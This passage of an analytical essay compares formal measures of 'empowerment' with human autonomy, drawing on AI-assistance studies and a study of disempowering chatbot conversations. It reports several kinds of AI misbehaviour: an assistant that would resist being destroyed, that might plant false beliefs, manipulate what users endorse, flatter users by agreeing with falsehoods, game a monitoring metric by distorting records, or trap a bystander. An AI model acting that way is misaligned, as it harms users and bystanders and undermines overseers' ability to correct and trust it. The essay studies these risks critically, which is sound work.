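Du's substitute worked in simple settings but not in harder ones. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues compared it with their own method, partly by testing both in Overcooked, a computer game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cook being helped was a program trained to imitate people. In the most cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, one that acted at random scored 69, one that tried to infer the cook's rewards scored 39, and one that used Du's substitute scored 5. Relying on a bad estimate of someone's empowerment can evidently be worse than acting at random.

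Myers and colleagues also proved a link between their version of empowerment and the average reward a person gets. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state the world could be in. Real goals are rarely like that. A cook, for example, cares about serving the soup but not about where each onion is. They also warn that having more options can conflict with what someone wants. A couple who want a child will have fewer choices of holiday once they have one, but they wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them.

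### What people could do and what they do

Myers and colleagues replaced channel capacity with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's actions and the future, given how she actually behaves. It is easier to estimate than channel capacity because an assistant can watch what she does, but not everything she might have done.

The difference is larger than it sounds. Imagine a machine that makes tea or coffee, whichever button someone presses.

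| | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| She picks each drink half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She picks tea nine times in ten | 1 bit | .47 bits |
| She always picks tea | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If the coffee runs out, the third woman's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, but her effective empowerment stays at 0, so by the effective measure she has lost nothing. This may seem right because she never drinks coffee, but a landlord could use the same reasoning to justify locking a door that his tenant had never used. Another odd result, in a case this simple, is that someone who knows exactly what she wants and always gets it scores lower on the effective measure than someone who picks at random.

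### Code suggestions that stop early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then suggest too much, so the programmer accepts a large block and has to fix the part based on a wrong guess.

They reasoned that a programmer who is typing something predictable has little effective empowerment, because what she types next hardly affects what follows, and that an assistant should type that part for her and then stop. To train one, they cut off existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of text was. The assistant learned to supply the longest stretch that stayed above a set likelihood. It might complete the routine opening of a function and leave the programmer to decide what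 the function does.

Eighteen programmers then used this assistant for 15 minutes and another for 15 minutes, without knowing which was which. The other was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

| | Trained with the empowerment method | Untrained, limited length |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per programmer | 208 | 333 |
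| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78 per cent is 14 people out of 18. Ellis and colleagues report a p-value of .015, which includes only results in their assistant's favour. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to .03, so the preference is probably real. A smaller majority, 11 of the 18, judged the new assistant's suggestions more relevant.

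What they liked about it is less clear. The new assistant interrupted less often and made suggestions about half as long, and it had also been trained on competition problems like those in the study. Either difference could explain the preference without empowerment. Simulations in which another language model played the programmer help a little, because Ellis and colleagues could compare more assistants, including some trained on the same programs to give suggestions of a fixed or random length. The simulated programmer's success rate with the new assistant was on average 192 per cent higher than with a conventionally trained one, or nearly three times as high.

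The training also approximates effective empowerment by the unpredictability of what someone does next, which can overestimate it. Effective empowerment can't be higher than this unpredictability, so the assistant can always safely take over predictable text. But unpredictable text may not matter. The assistant would have trouble guessing whether a programmer will call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", though the program would run the same way with any of them.

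### People the assistant isn't helping

A person's empowerment falls when other people's actions make the results of her own actions less predictable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but when one was stronger, it came to dominate the other.

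An assistant that works for one person may cause similar trouble for others nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that nobody else can find one. The assistant can do this without intending any harm, because its objective doesn't include the other staff.

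They tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander, some movable boxes and an assistant trained to help only the user. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its value when the assistant acted at random. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less than this baseline, for an assistant that maximised the user's effective empowerment and for one that tried to infer the user's goal. Each row covers 100 layouts.

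| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's effective empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing him did not help the user. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever he moved near the user, which accounts for the 96 per cent.

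Yang and colleagues' definition includes any loss, however small. If they applied it strictly, an assistant that helped and hindered bystanders equally often would score about 50 per cent, so most of the figures in the first column are less alarming than they look. Still, a bystander who loses out in a quarter of all layouts has reason to complain, particularly if he never agreed to have the assistant there.

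The obvious remedy is to count the bystander too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's effective empowerment, and tested it in 106 layouts where helping the user had reduced the bystander's. The new assistant raised the bystander's effective empowerment in 52 per cent of these layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They weighted both people equally, and note that there is no agreed way to choose the weights.

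### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection to achieving anything. They start from a set of goals that a person might have, each defined as a set of states in which she would have what she wanted. For each goal g they ask how likely she would be to reach it if she tried, with a small discount for delay. Call this probability C(g). Her power is then

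power = log₂ of the sum, over all the goals, of C(g)^ζ.

A person who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ gives extra weight to reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. With that setting, a woman who can have either of two jobs for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A woman with a 50 per cent chance of getting whichever of four jobs she tries for has log₂(4 × .25) = 0 bits.

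The formula follows from a list of conditions. For example, adding a goal she can't reach must leave her power unchanged, and her power over two unrelated matters together must equal the sum of her power over each. These conditions are reasonable, but other conditions would give other formulas.

The probabilities come from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the thing she wants as any particular other thing. Heitzig and Potham's formula, with ζ = 2 and no discount, gives these results:

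| Options | Chance she gets what she wants | Goal attainment measure | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows, because it assumes the person choosing could use every option perfectly. The goal attainment measure peaks at 19 options. Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but with 19 options the person would get the wrong thing nearly half the time, and many people would rather have the menu of five. A designer could lower the peak to nine or ten options by raising ζ to 3.

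Allowing for mistakes also gives an assistant a reason to check before acting, which maximising empowerment does not. For someone who misspeaks 10 per cent of the time and loses 1 per cent of her goal's value with each step of delay, C(g) is .89 if the assistant obeys at once and .964 if it asks her to confirm once. Asking twice lowers it to .958, because the extra delay loses more value than the second check saves by preventing errors.

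Heitzig and Potham combine the power of a group's members so that losses to the weakest count most. With their inequality setting at 1, if two people have 1 bit of power each and one loses theirs, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. An assistant with this objective would have a strong reason not to trap Yang and colleagues' bystander in a corner.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the assistant would also have some reasons to behave badly. It might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. It would usually let people pause it but would try to stop them from destroying it, since they would lose its help permanently. It would have no particular reason to keep people from depending on it, although Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan for a small chance that it will break down. Their mathematical analysis supports only the prediction about pausing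 and destruction, and only in a very simple situation. The other predictions are informal, and how such an assistant would behave around real people is still unknown.

### A board of useless switches

Empowerment and goal attainment can rank the same two situations in opposite order. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either block all four goals and give her seven switches that affect nothing she cares about, or freeze the switches and let her reach any of the four goals.

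With the board, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With real assistance, she can go to one of four goals at one of three moments, or never go at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the board rather than real assistance.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories here, whereas the original definition of empowerment counts only final states. The switches still score higher than real assistance under the original definition. After three steps, the switches can be in 64 different arrangements, which is 6 bits, while real assistance leads to only five final states, which is 2.32 bits.

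To explain how the measures are related, they put two others between them. *Goal revelation* is how much an observer could learn about which goal she was pursuing by watching what happened. *Directed information* is how much her actual behaviour shapes what follows, allowing for the fact that she reacts to events as she goes. They prove that the four quantities always come in the same order, starting from a minimum that they calculate from goal attainment:

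attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

| | Question it answers | Switches | Real assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainment floor | How much must events reveal about her goal, given how reliably she could reach each one? | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | How much do events reveal about her goal? | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Directed information | How much does her behaviour shape events? | 0 bits | 2 bits |
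| Empowerment | How much could any behaviour shape events? | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |

The first step holds because if a person nearly always gets what she wants, anyone can tell what she wanted from what she got. The second holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. The last holds because her actual behaviour is one of the patterns over which the definition takes the maximum.

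High goal attainment therefore guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, but an agent can have high empowerment without attaining its goals. With enough switches or time, the gap between empowerment and goal attainment can be arbitrarily large.

The example is contrived, since few assistants have to choose between blocking everything and freezing a switchboard, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In 57.8 per cent of environments, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. Two unrelated measures would pick the same state out of 50 only 2 per cent of the time, so this is far more agreement than chance would produce, although the researchers liken it to a coin flip. In the other environments the two measures usually came close to agreeing, and the state with the most goal revelation was on average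 at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

In these environments, however, every outcome was a possible goal for somebody, so no switch was useless. Software often has many useless options. For example, a phone with 200 wallpapers and a broken dialler has many reachable states, even though it can't make calls.

### Swapped buttons

Goal revelation ignores the useless switches, but it has its own problem, which the earlier example of the lamp switch that always failed partly illustrates.

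Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface through which a person pursues one of two goals. It achieves her goal 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about which goal she was pursuing. An observer can therefore identify her goal 90 per cent of the time, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now someone swaps the two results, so that pursuing either goal produces the other.

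| | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching each goal | Attainment floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working interface | .9 bits | .9 | .53 bits |
| Swapped interface | .9 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap can work out what she wanted as easily as before, but she never gets it. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the interface responds as much as before.

In real life she would probably notice after a few tries and start using the buttons backwards. The example assumes that she doesn't, and it is most relevant where people get only one attempt or can't easily see what went wrong. A person who asks an assistant to choose a pension for her may not find out for twenty years that it chose badly.

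Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest a way to monitor a service that people already use. The operator records how often people get what they were trying to get, p, and how often they would get it by chance, q. Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If people succeed 80 per cent of the time and would succeed 15 per cent of the time by luck, the formula gives about 1.5 bits. It also gives a positive number when people do worse than chance, as they would with swapped buttons, so the operator has to check that p is larger than q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system to raise this number, because it might learn to distort the records instead. They don't claim any of their measures would be a safe objective by itself.

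### Who writes the list of goals

Goal attainment avoids both problems, but only if the designer chooses the goals well. If the designer treats every arrangement of the seven switches as a possible goal, the board again scores 6 bits and real assistance scores 2.32. Heitzig and Potham show that, in a simple one-step case, their measure is never lower than empowerment if every final state counts as a goal, the person makes no mistakes and ζ is 1.

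The list also determines how much each part of life counts. A designer could split the goal "living near my daughter" into twenty streets and "having a blue kitchen" into fifty shades. Someone who was certain to get whichever shade they chose would then have 5.64 bits, while someone who was certain to get whichever street they chose would have only 4.32.

Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, so that an assistant needn't collect information about individuals. The list could be sensible for most people and still leave out something that matters a great deal to a few, such as a nun's wish to live under obedience. Even a complete list would contain only the states a person might want, not their reasons for wanting them.

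## Whether empowerment mistakes control for autonomy

Empowerment leaves out people's goals as well as their reasons for having them. This suggests an argument:

1. A person's autonomy depends on her reasons for acting and on whether she endorses them.
2. Her empowerment depends only on which actions she could take, which states they would lead to, and how many steps ahead the calculation looks.
3. Either one can change while the other stays the same.
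4. So empowerment doesn't measure autonomy.
5. Anyone who uses it to measure autonomy is therefore confusing autonomy with control over outcomes.

The empowerment formula measures control, and any mistake lies in using it to judge autonomy. A doctor who judged children's height by weighing them would often be wrong in the same way, even with accurate scales.

The claim about what empowerment depends on follows from the definition. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the pattern of behaviour that gives the highest score "a device for scoring the state", not a prediction of what a person will do, and they point out that no goal appears in the formula. The formula therefore can't include a person's reasons for having her goals. The claim that autonomy and empowerment can change separately needs examples.

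### Your money or your life

A man stops a woman in the street and asks for money. She can give him her purse or keep it, so there are two possible outcomes and she has 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose he threatens her with a gun, so she can hand over the purse and live, or refuse and die. She still has two possible outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment, but if she hands over the purse, she now does it from fear instead of kindness.

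Looking further ahead changes the result. Suppose that afterwards she could go to any of four places, with or without her purse. Without the gun she has eight possible futures, or 3 bits. With the gun she has five, or 2.32 bits, because she can either go to one of the four places without her purse or be dead. Her empowerment is lower with the gun only because she couldn't go anywhere if she were dead.

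A blackmailer can pressure her without reducing her empowerment. Suppose he threatens to tell her sister a secret unless she pays. She can still go to the same four places whether she pays or not, so she has eight possible futures, or 3 bits of empowerment, as she would without the threat. Her empowerment also stays the same if she gives money only because she would feel guilty about refusing.

Effective empowerment, which uses a person's actual behaviour, seems to detect coercion better, but it can't distinguish coercion from conviction. If a woman gives money to half the people who ask, she has 1 bit. At gunpoint she might hand over her purse 99 times in 100, and her effective empowerment would fall to .08 bits. But a woman who gives to 99 in 100 people who ask, because she believes in sharing what she has, would also score .08 bits. The score depends on how predictable someone's behaviour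 is, and both fear and conviction can make people predictable.

### A helper in the house

Empowerment can also change while a person's autonomy stays the same. A woman who uses a wheelchair can reach only two rooms of a house by herself because the others have steps. The table shows her empowerment with different kinds of help.

| | Rooms she could end up in by her own choices | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
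| She is alone | 2 | 1 bit |
| A helper takes her to any room she asks for | 8 | 3 bits |
| A trusted helper always picks the room | 1 | 0 bits |

The trusted helper may take her somewhere different every day and choose better than she would. Her empowerment is still 0, because nothing she does affects where she goes. Yang and colleagues explain that a place can remain accessible to someone entirely because of what other people do, without adding to her empowerment. But she may be glad to leave the choice to him, in which case she is relying on him autonomously, like the woman with the bank account.

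A score of zero doesn't always mean that an agent is dead, although Salge and colleagues write that the two are equivalent from the point of view of empowerment. Death does imply a score of zero. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) explains that an agent in a state it can never leave has no empowerment, since every action has the same result. But a living person can also score zero because somebody else is making the decisions.

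The example is extreme. Most trusted helpers would turn round if she frowned at the library door. Her frown would then affect where she ends up, so it would restore at least a fraction of a bit of empowerment.

Suppose she can also dismiss the helper, but the dismissal takes effect only after he finishes the current trip. Looking one trip ahead, her empowerment is still 0 bits. Looking two trips ahead, she could end up in the next room he picks or in either of the two she can reach alone. If those are three different rooms, her empowerment is 1.58 bits.

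An assistant that tries to maximise her empowerment one trip ahead would send the helper away, since she has 1 bit alone and 0 bits with him. If it looked two trips ahead, it would keep him, since she has 1.58 bits with him and only 1 bit alone. Her reasons for trusting him and her opinion of the arrangement are the same in both cases. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* also warns that short-term and long-term empowerment will generally lead to different actions.

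Empowerment also differs from independence. The helper who goes where she asks raises her empowerment from 1 bit to 3 while making her more dependent on someone else. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes powerful people as able to rely on others to bring about what they want. Machines can have the same effect. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021) gives the example of a crane, which lets people move things they could never lift themselves.

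### What researchers say it measures

The researchers who invented empowerment mostly described it accurately. The subtitle of their 2005 paper calls it a "measure of control". Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) say in *Keep Your Options Open* that it quantifies "the options available and visible to the organism". Salge and colleagues add that the effects of an agent's actions count only if the agent can sense them. None of these descriptions mentions endorsement.

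Some later researchers describe empowerment in broader terms. Yang and colleagues treat a loss of empowerment as a loss of "agency". Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as people's ability to bring about "desired changes", although their formula doesn't include anyone's desires. *AvE* goes furthest, saying that empowerment "aims to enhance the element of *autonomy* in the human" and so offers a way to avoid assistants that help too much and constrict people.

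"Autonomy" has another meaning in robotics, which may explain why that sounds like the confusion in the argument. In a "shared autonomy" task, such as the lunar-lander game Du and colleagues used to test their assistant, a person and a machine steer together, and giving the person more autonomy means letting her do more of the steering. Du and colleagues also call for research on how different types of autonomy matter to different people.

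*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarises a distinction the philosopher Carina Prunkl drew in 2024. Autonomy as authenticity means pursuing goals that are truly one's own, and autonomy as agency means being able to pursue goals and influence the world. Empowerment plausibly measures part of autonomy as agency. The mistake is to assume that an assistant which increases someone's agency has also protected her authenticity. *AvE* can lead readers to make that assumption but doesn't depend on it, since its experiments concern how well people reach their goals.

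### The case for using it anyway

Having more options and being more autonomous may usually go together, even if invented examples can separate them. The students in Zuckerman's experiment who chose their own puzzles were more motivated later, and young Belgians who had left home endorsed their living arrangements more (r = .39). People with more options can also act on new reasons if they no longer find their old ones convincing, as the modern nun can. Neither study measured empowerment in bits, so they are only indirect evidence that raising it would make people more autonomous. But they suggest that an assistant that takes options away will often make people less autonomous.

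Options are especially useful when an assistant doesn't know what someone wants. It could try to learn their preferences instead, but Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to satisfy preferences may also learn to manipulate people.

The danger of manipulation is probably the best argument for empowerment. Suppose a company rewards its assistant whenever a user says she endorses what it did. The assistant could earn the reward by doing things she would endorse anyway, or by changing what she endorses, which may often be easier. Persuading her to like something wouldn't raise her empowerment, because the formula doesn't include her opinions.

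But this also means that the assistant has no reason to leave her opinions alone. The man whose group leader skilfully recruited him could have as much empowerment as before they met. And an assistant that maximises *effective* empowerment could increase it by changing what people want. If it persuaded someone who always drinks tea to have coffee half the time, her effective empowerment would rise from 0 to 1 bit, even if she had been happy with tea.

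Empowerment is therefore a better guide for a robot clearing boxes from a corridor than for an assistant that someone talks to every day. The robot meets people briefly, knows little about them and can hardly affect what they want, whereas the assistant may know a lot about its user and could change her mind about many things over a year of conversations.

### Is competence a better match?

Control over outcomes belongs with competence in Deci and Ryan's theory, so empowerment may be closer to that need. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, compared the need with methods from reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns from rewards. They began with an analysis by Deterding and colleagues, who read texts on self-determination theory from 1985 to 2023 and found that "competence" covered four different things:

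- *effectance*, or noticing that one's actions have effects, intended or not
- *skill use*, or noticing a chance to use a skill, or that one is using it
- *task performance*, or doing well at something one meant to do
- *capacity growth*, or noticing that one's skills are getting stronger or more varied

Lintunen and colleagues match a method based on empowerment to two of these, finding chances to use a skill and widening one's range of skills. An agent using this method tries a skill and then earns a reward if the place where it ends up reveals which skill it used. The reward is larger for skills it rarely chooses:

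reward = log₂ q − log₂ p,

where q is the probability that an observer who saw the start and end of the attempt would give to the skill the agent really used, and p is how often the agent chooses that skill.

Suppose a robot has four skills and uses each a quarter of the time. If each skill leads to a different place, an observer can always identify the skill, and the reward for every attempt is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. If two of the skills lead to the same place, the observer can only guess between them. The reward for using either one is then 1 bit, and the average falls to 1.5 bits. The reward therefore encourages the robot to develop skills with different results.

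Effectance is a better match for a different method, which rewards an agent for how much it changes what it observes. The reward shrinks as a state becomes familiar, so the same change earns half as much on the agent's fourth visit as on its first. Task performance requires a goal, and one system that fits it sets its own goals and earns more the closer it gets to them. Empowerment has no goals, so it leaves out perhaps the most familiar kind of competence, succeeding at what one set out to do.

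Empowerment can also rise without anyone feeling more capable. The woman with the wheelchair gains 2 bits when a helper starts taking her wherever she asks, but asking to be taken to the kitchen isn't much of an achievement. If she learned to get up the steps by herself, she might be proud even if that let her reach only one more room. Salge and colleagues note that their measure isn't meant to encourage exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment can be satisfied while knowing little about its surroundings. A person in that position would have little chance to feel that her skills were growing.

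There is some evidence that people care about empowerment in their own lives. Lintunen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Brändle and colleagues found that it contributed to how people explored a creative video game, where it meant trying things that would open up many more options. But the proposed matches with competence are theoretical, and Lintunen and colleagues say researchers still need to test them in people. Empowerment seems to be a partial measure of the conditions for competence. It has even less to do with relatedness, since its value would be the same whether the helper were a brother or a machine.

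### Adding goals

Goal attainment measures can improve on empowerment when someone makes a threat. The robber takes away the woman's chance to keep both her purse and her life. If the list of goals contains "alive with the purse" and "alive without it", she can reach either one before he threatens her and only the second afterwards. Her score falls from 1 bit to 0, not counting any goal she had already reached at the start.

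This depends on leaving death off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state to satisfy at least one goal, so that their measure never falls below zero. If a designer met this requirement by making each outcome a separate goal, being shot would count as something the threatened person might have wanted, and she would have 1 bit both before and after the threat. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement, so a designer can exclude outcomes that nobody wants.

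Guilt is harder to deal with. Suppose a woman spends most weekends visiting her mother because she would feel terrible if she didn't, and would love to spend them painting. An assistant can make one of these certain and leave the other at 50 per cent. With Heitzig and Potham's suggested setting, her score is

log₂(1² + .5²) = .32 bits

whichever one it chooses. This follows from a condition they call neutrality, which makes the score depend on how attainable her goals are but not on which goals they are. They chose it deliberately, so that the assistant wouldn't need to know anyone's actual goals.

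They also suggest a compromise, in which the assistant gradually learns what a person wants and gives more weight to her more likely goals. Here this could make things worse. If the assistant sees her visit her mother nine weekends out of ten, it might give the visits a weight of .9 and painting a weight of .1. Making the visits certain gives a weighted sum of .9 × 1 + .1 × .25 = .925, while making painting certain gives .1 × 1 + .9 × .25 = .325. So the assistant would arrange lifts to her mother's house and leave painting to chance.

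A designer could add goals that include feelings, such as "at home painting, with a clear conscience". Guilt would then block a goal, much as the robber does. But the assistant would need information about her feelings, and its simplest solution might be to talk her out of feeling guilty. That could be kind if guilt is her only reason for going to her mother, but it would be a serious intrusion if she loves her mother and feels guilty for neglecting her.

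### What happens when people ask a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which has little to do with channel capacity. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentic, or her actions don't fit her values. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values could be empowered in this sense, although he has few options.

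This is much closer to autonomy than formal empowerment is. It also covers the runner whose doctor lied about her blood pressure, because her beliefs are false even though she endorses her reasons. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill one no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most often because the chatbot agreed with things it should have questioned. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

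These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that isn't very demanding on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Rating the potential for distorted actions again risks confusing reliance with a lack of autonomy. The model rated this potential as severe when someone left many decisions to the chatbot in several parts of life. The woman with the bank account might get that rating if she trusted a chatbot as she trusts her brother. The people with high ratings probably included some who relied on the chatbot autonomously and some who did not.

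Signs of regret are more informative. In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, the researchers found evidence that someone had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then saying "it wasn't me". This is very close to what Deci and Ryan mean by an external locus of causality. But people mostly regret messages that go badly. Someone who sent an equally uncharacteristic message and got a loving reply might never mention it.

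Contentment can be misleading too. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They did so much less often when they seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it.

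This supports the worry about rewarding an assistant for endorsement, since people often approve of a conversation that has misled them. It doesn't show that training on approval necessarily makes assistants worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program companies use in training assistants to predict which answers people would prefer. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. Choosing the answers the model rated highest didn't make such replies much more or less common.

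### What a repair would need

An assistant designed to protect autonomy would need to know people's reasons, which neither empowerment nor a list of goals provides. The obvious way to learn them is to ask. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in a relationship, and remember what each user values. For example, someone who had used a chatbot for a month to write to her ex-husband might welcome being asked whether the letters still sounded like her.

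But if the company then used her answers as a reward, training could teach the assistant to ask at a good moment or in a flattering way. It would be safer for independent researchers to ask her some weeks later and keep the answers out of training. They could use the separate ratings for valued reasons, guilt and outside pressure.

The researchers would also have to check what the assistant had told her. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising an assistant when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own, which would discourage one kind of lie. The penalty wouldn't help if the assistant was itself mistaken or told her only the truths that suited it.

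A randomised trial would show more than a survey. Some users could get an assistant that writes difficult personal messages on request, while others could get one that first asks what they want to say and why. Researchers would then compare the two groups' reasons, regrets and well-being over several months. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI. The trial proposed here could test whether the way people rely on an assistant makes any difference.

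Empowerment could still serve as a limit instead of a goal. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could forbid an assistant from letting people's power fall below its starting level. The assistant then couldn't trap anyone, and it wouldn't have to keep giving people options they don't want. But it also couldn't help with any choice that permanently closes off options, including many that people have good reasons to make.

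Suppose the woman with the bank account asks an assistant to draw up papers that let only her brother move the money. An assistant bound by a strict limit would refuse, however carefully she had thought about it. One that aimed only for her approval would draw them up immediately. An assistant could instead explain what she would be giving up, suggest that she talk to someone other than her brother, and ask her again in a month. The Catholic Church imposes a similar but much longer delay, making a novice wait years before she can take permanent vows.
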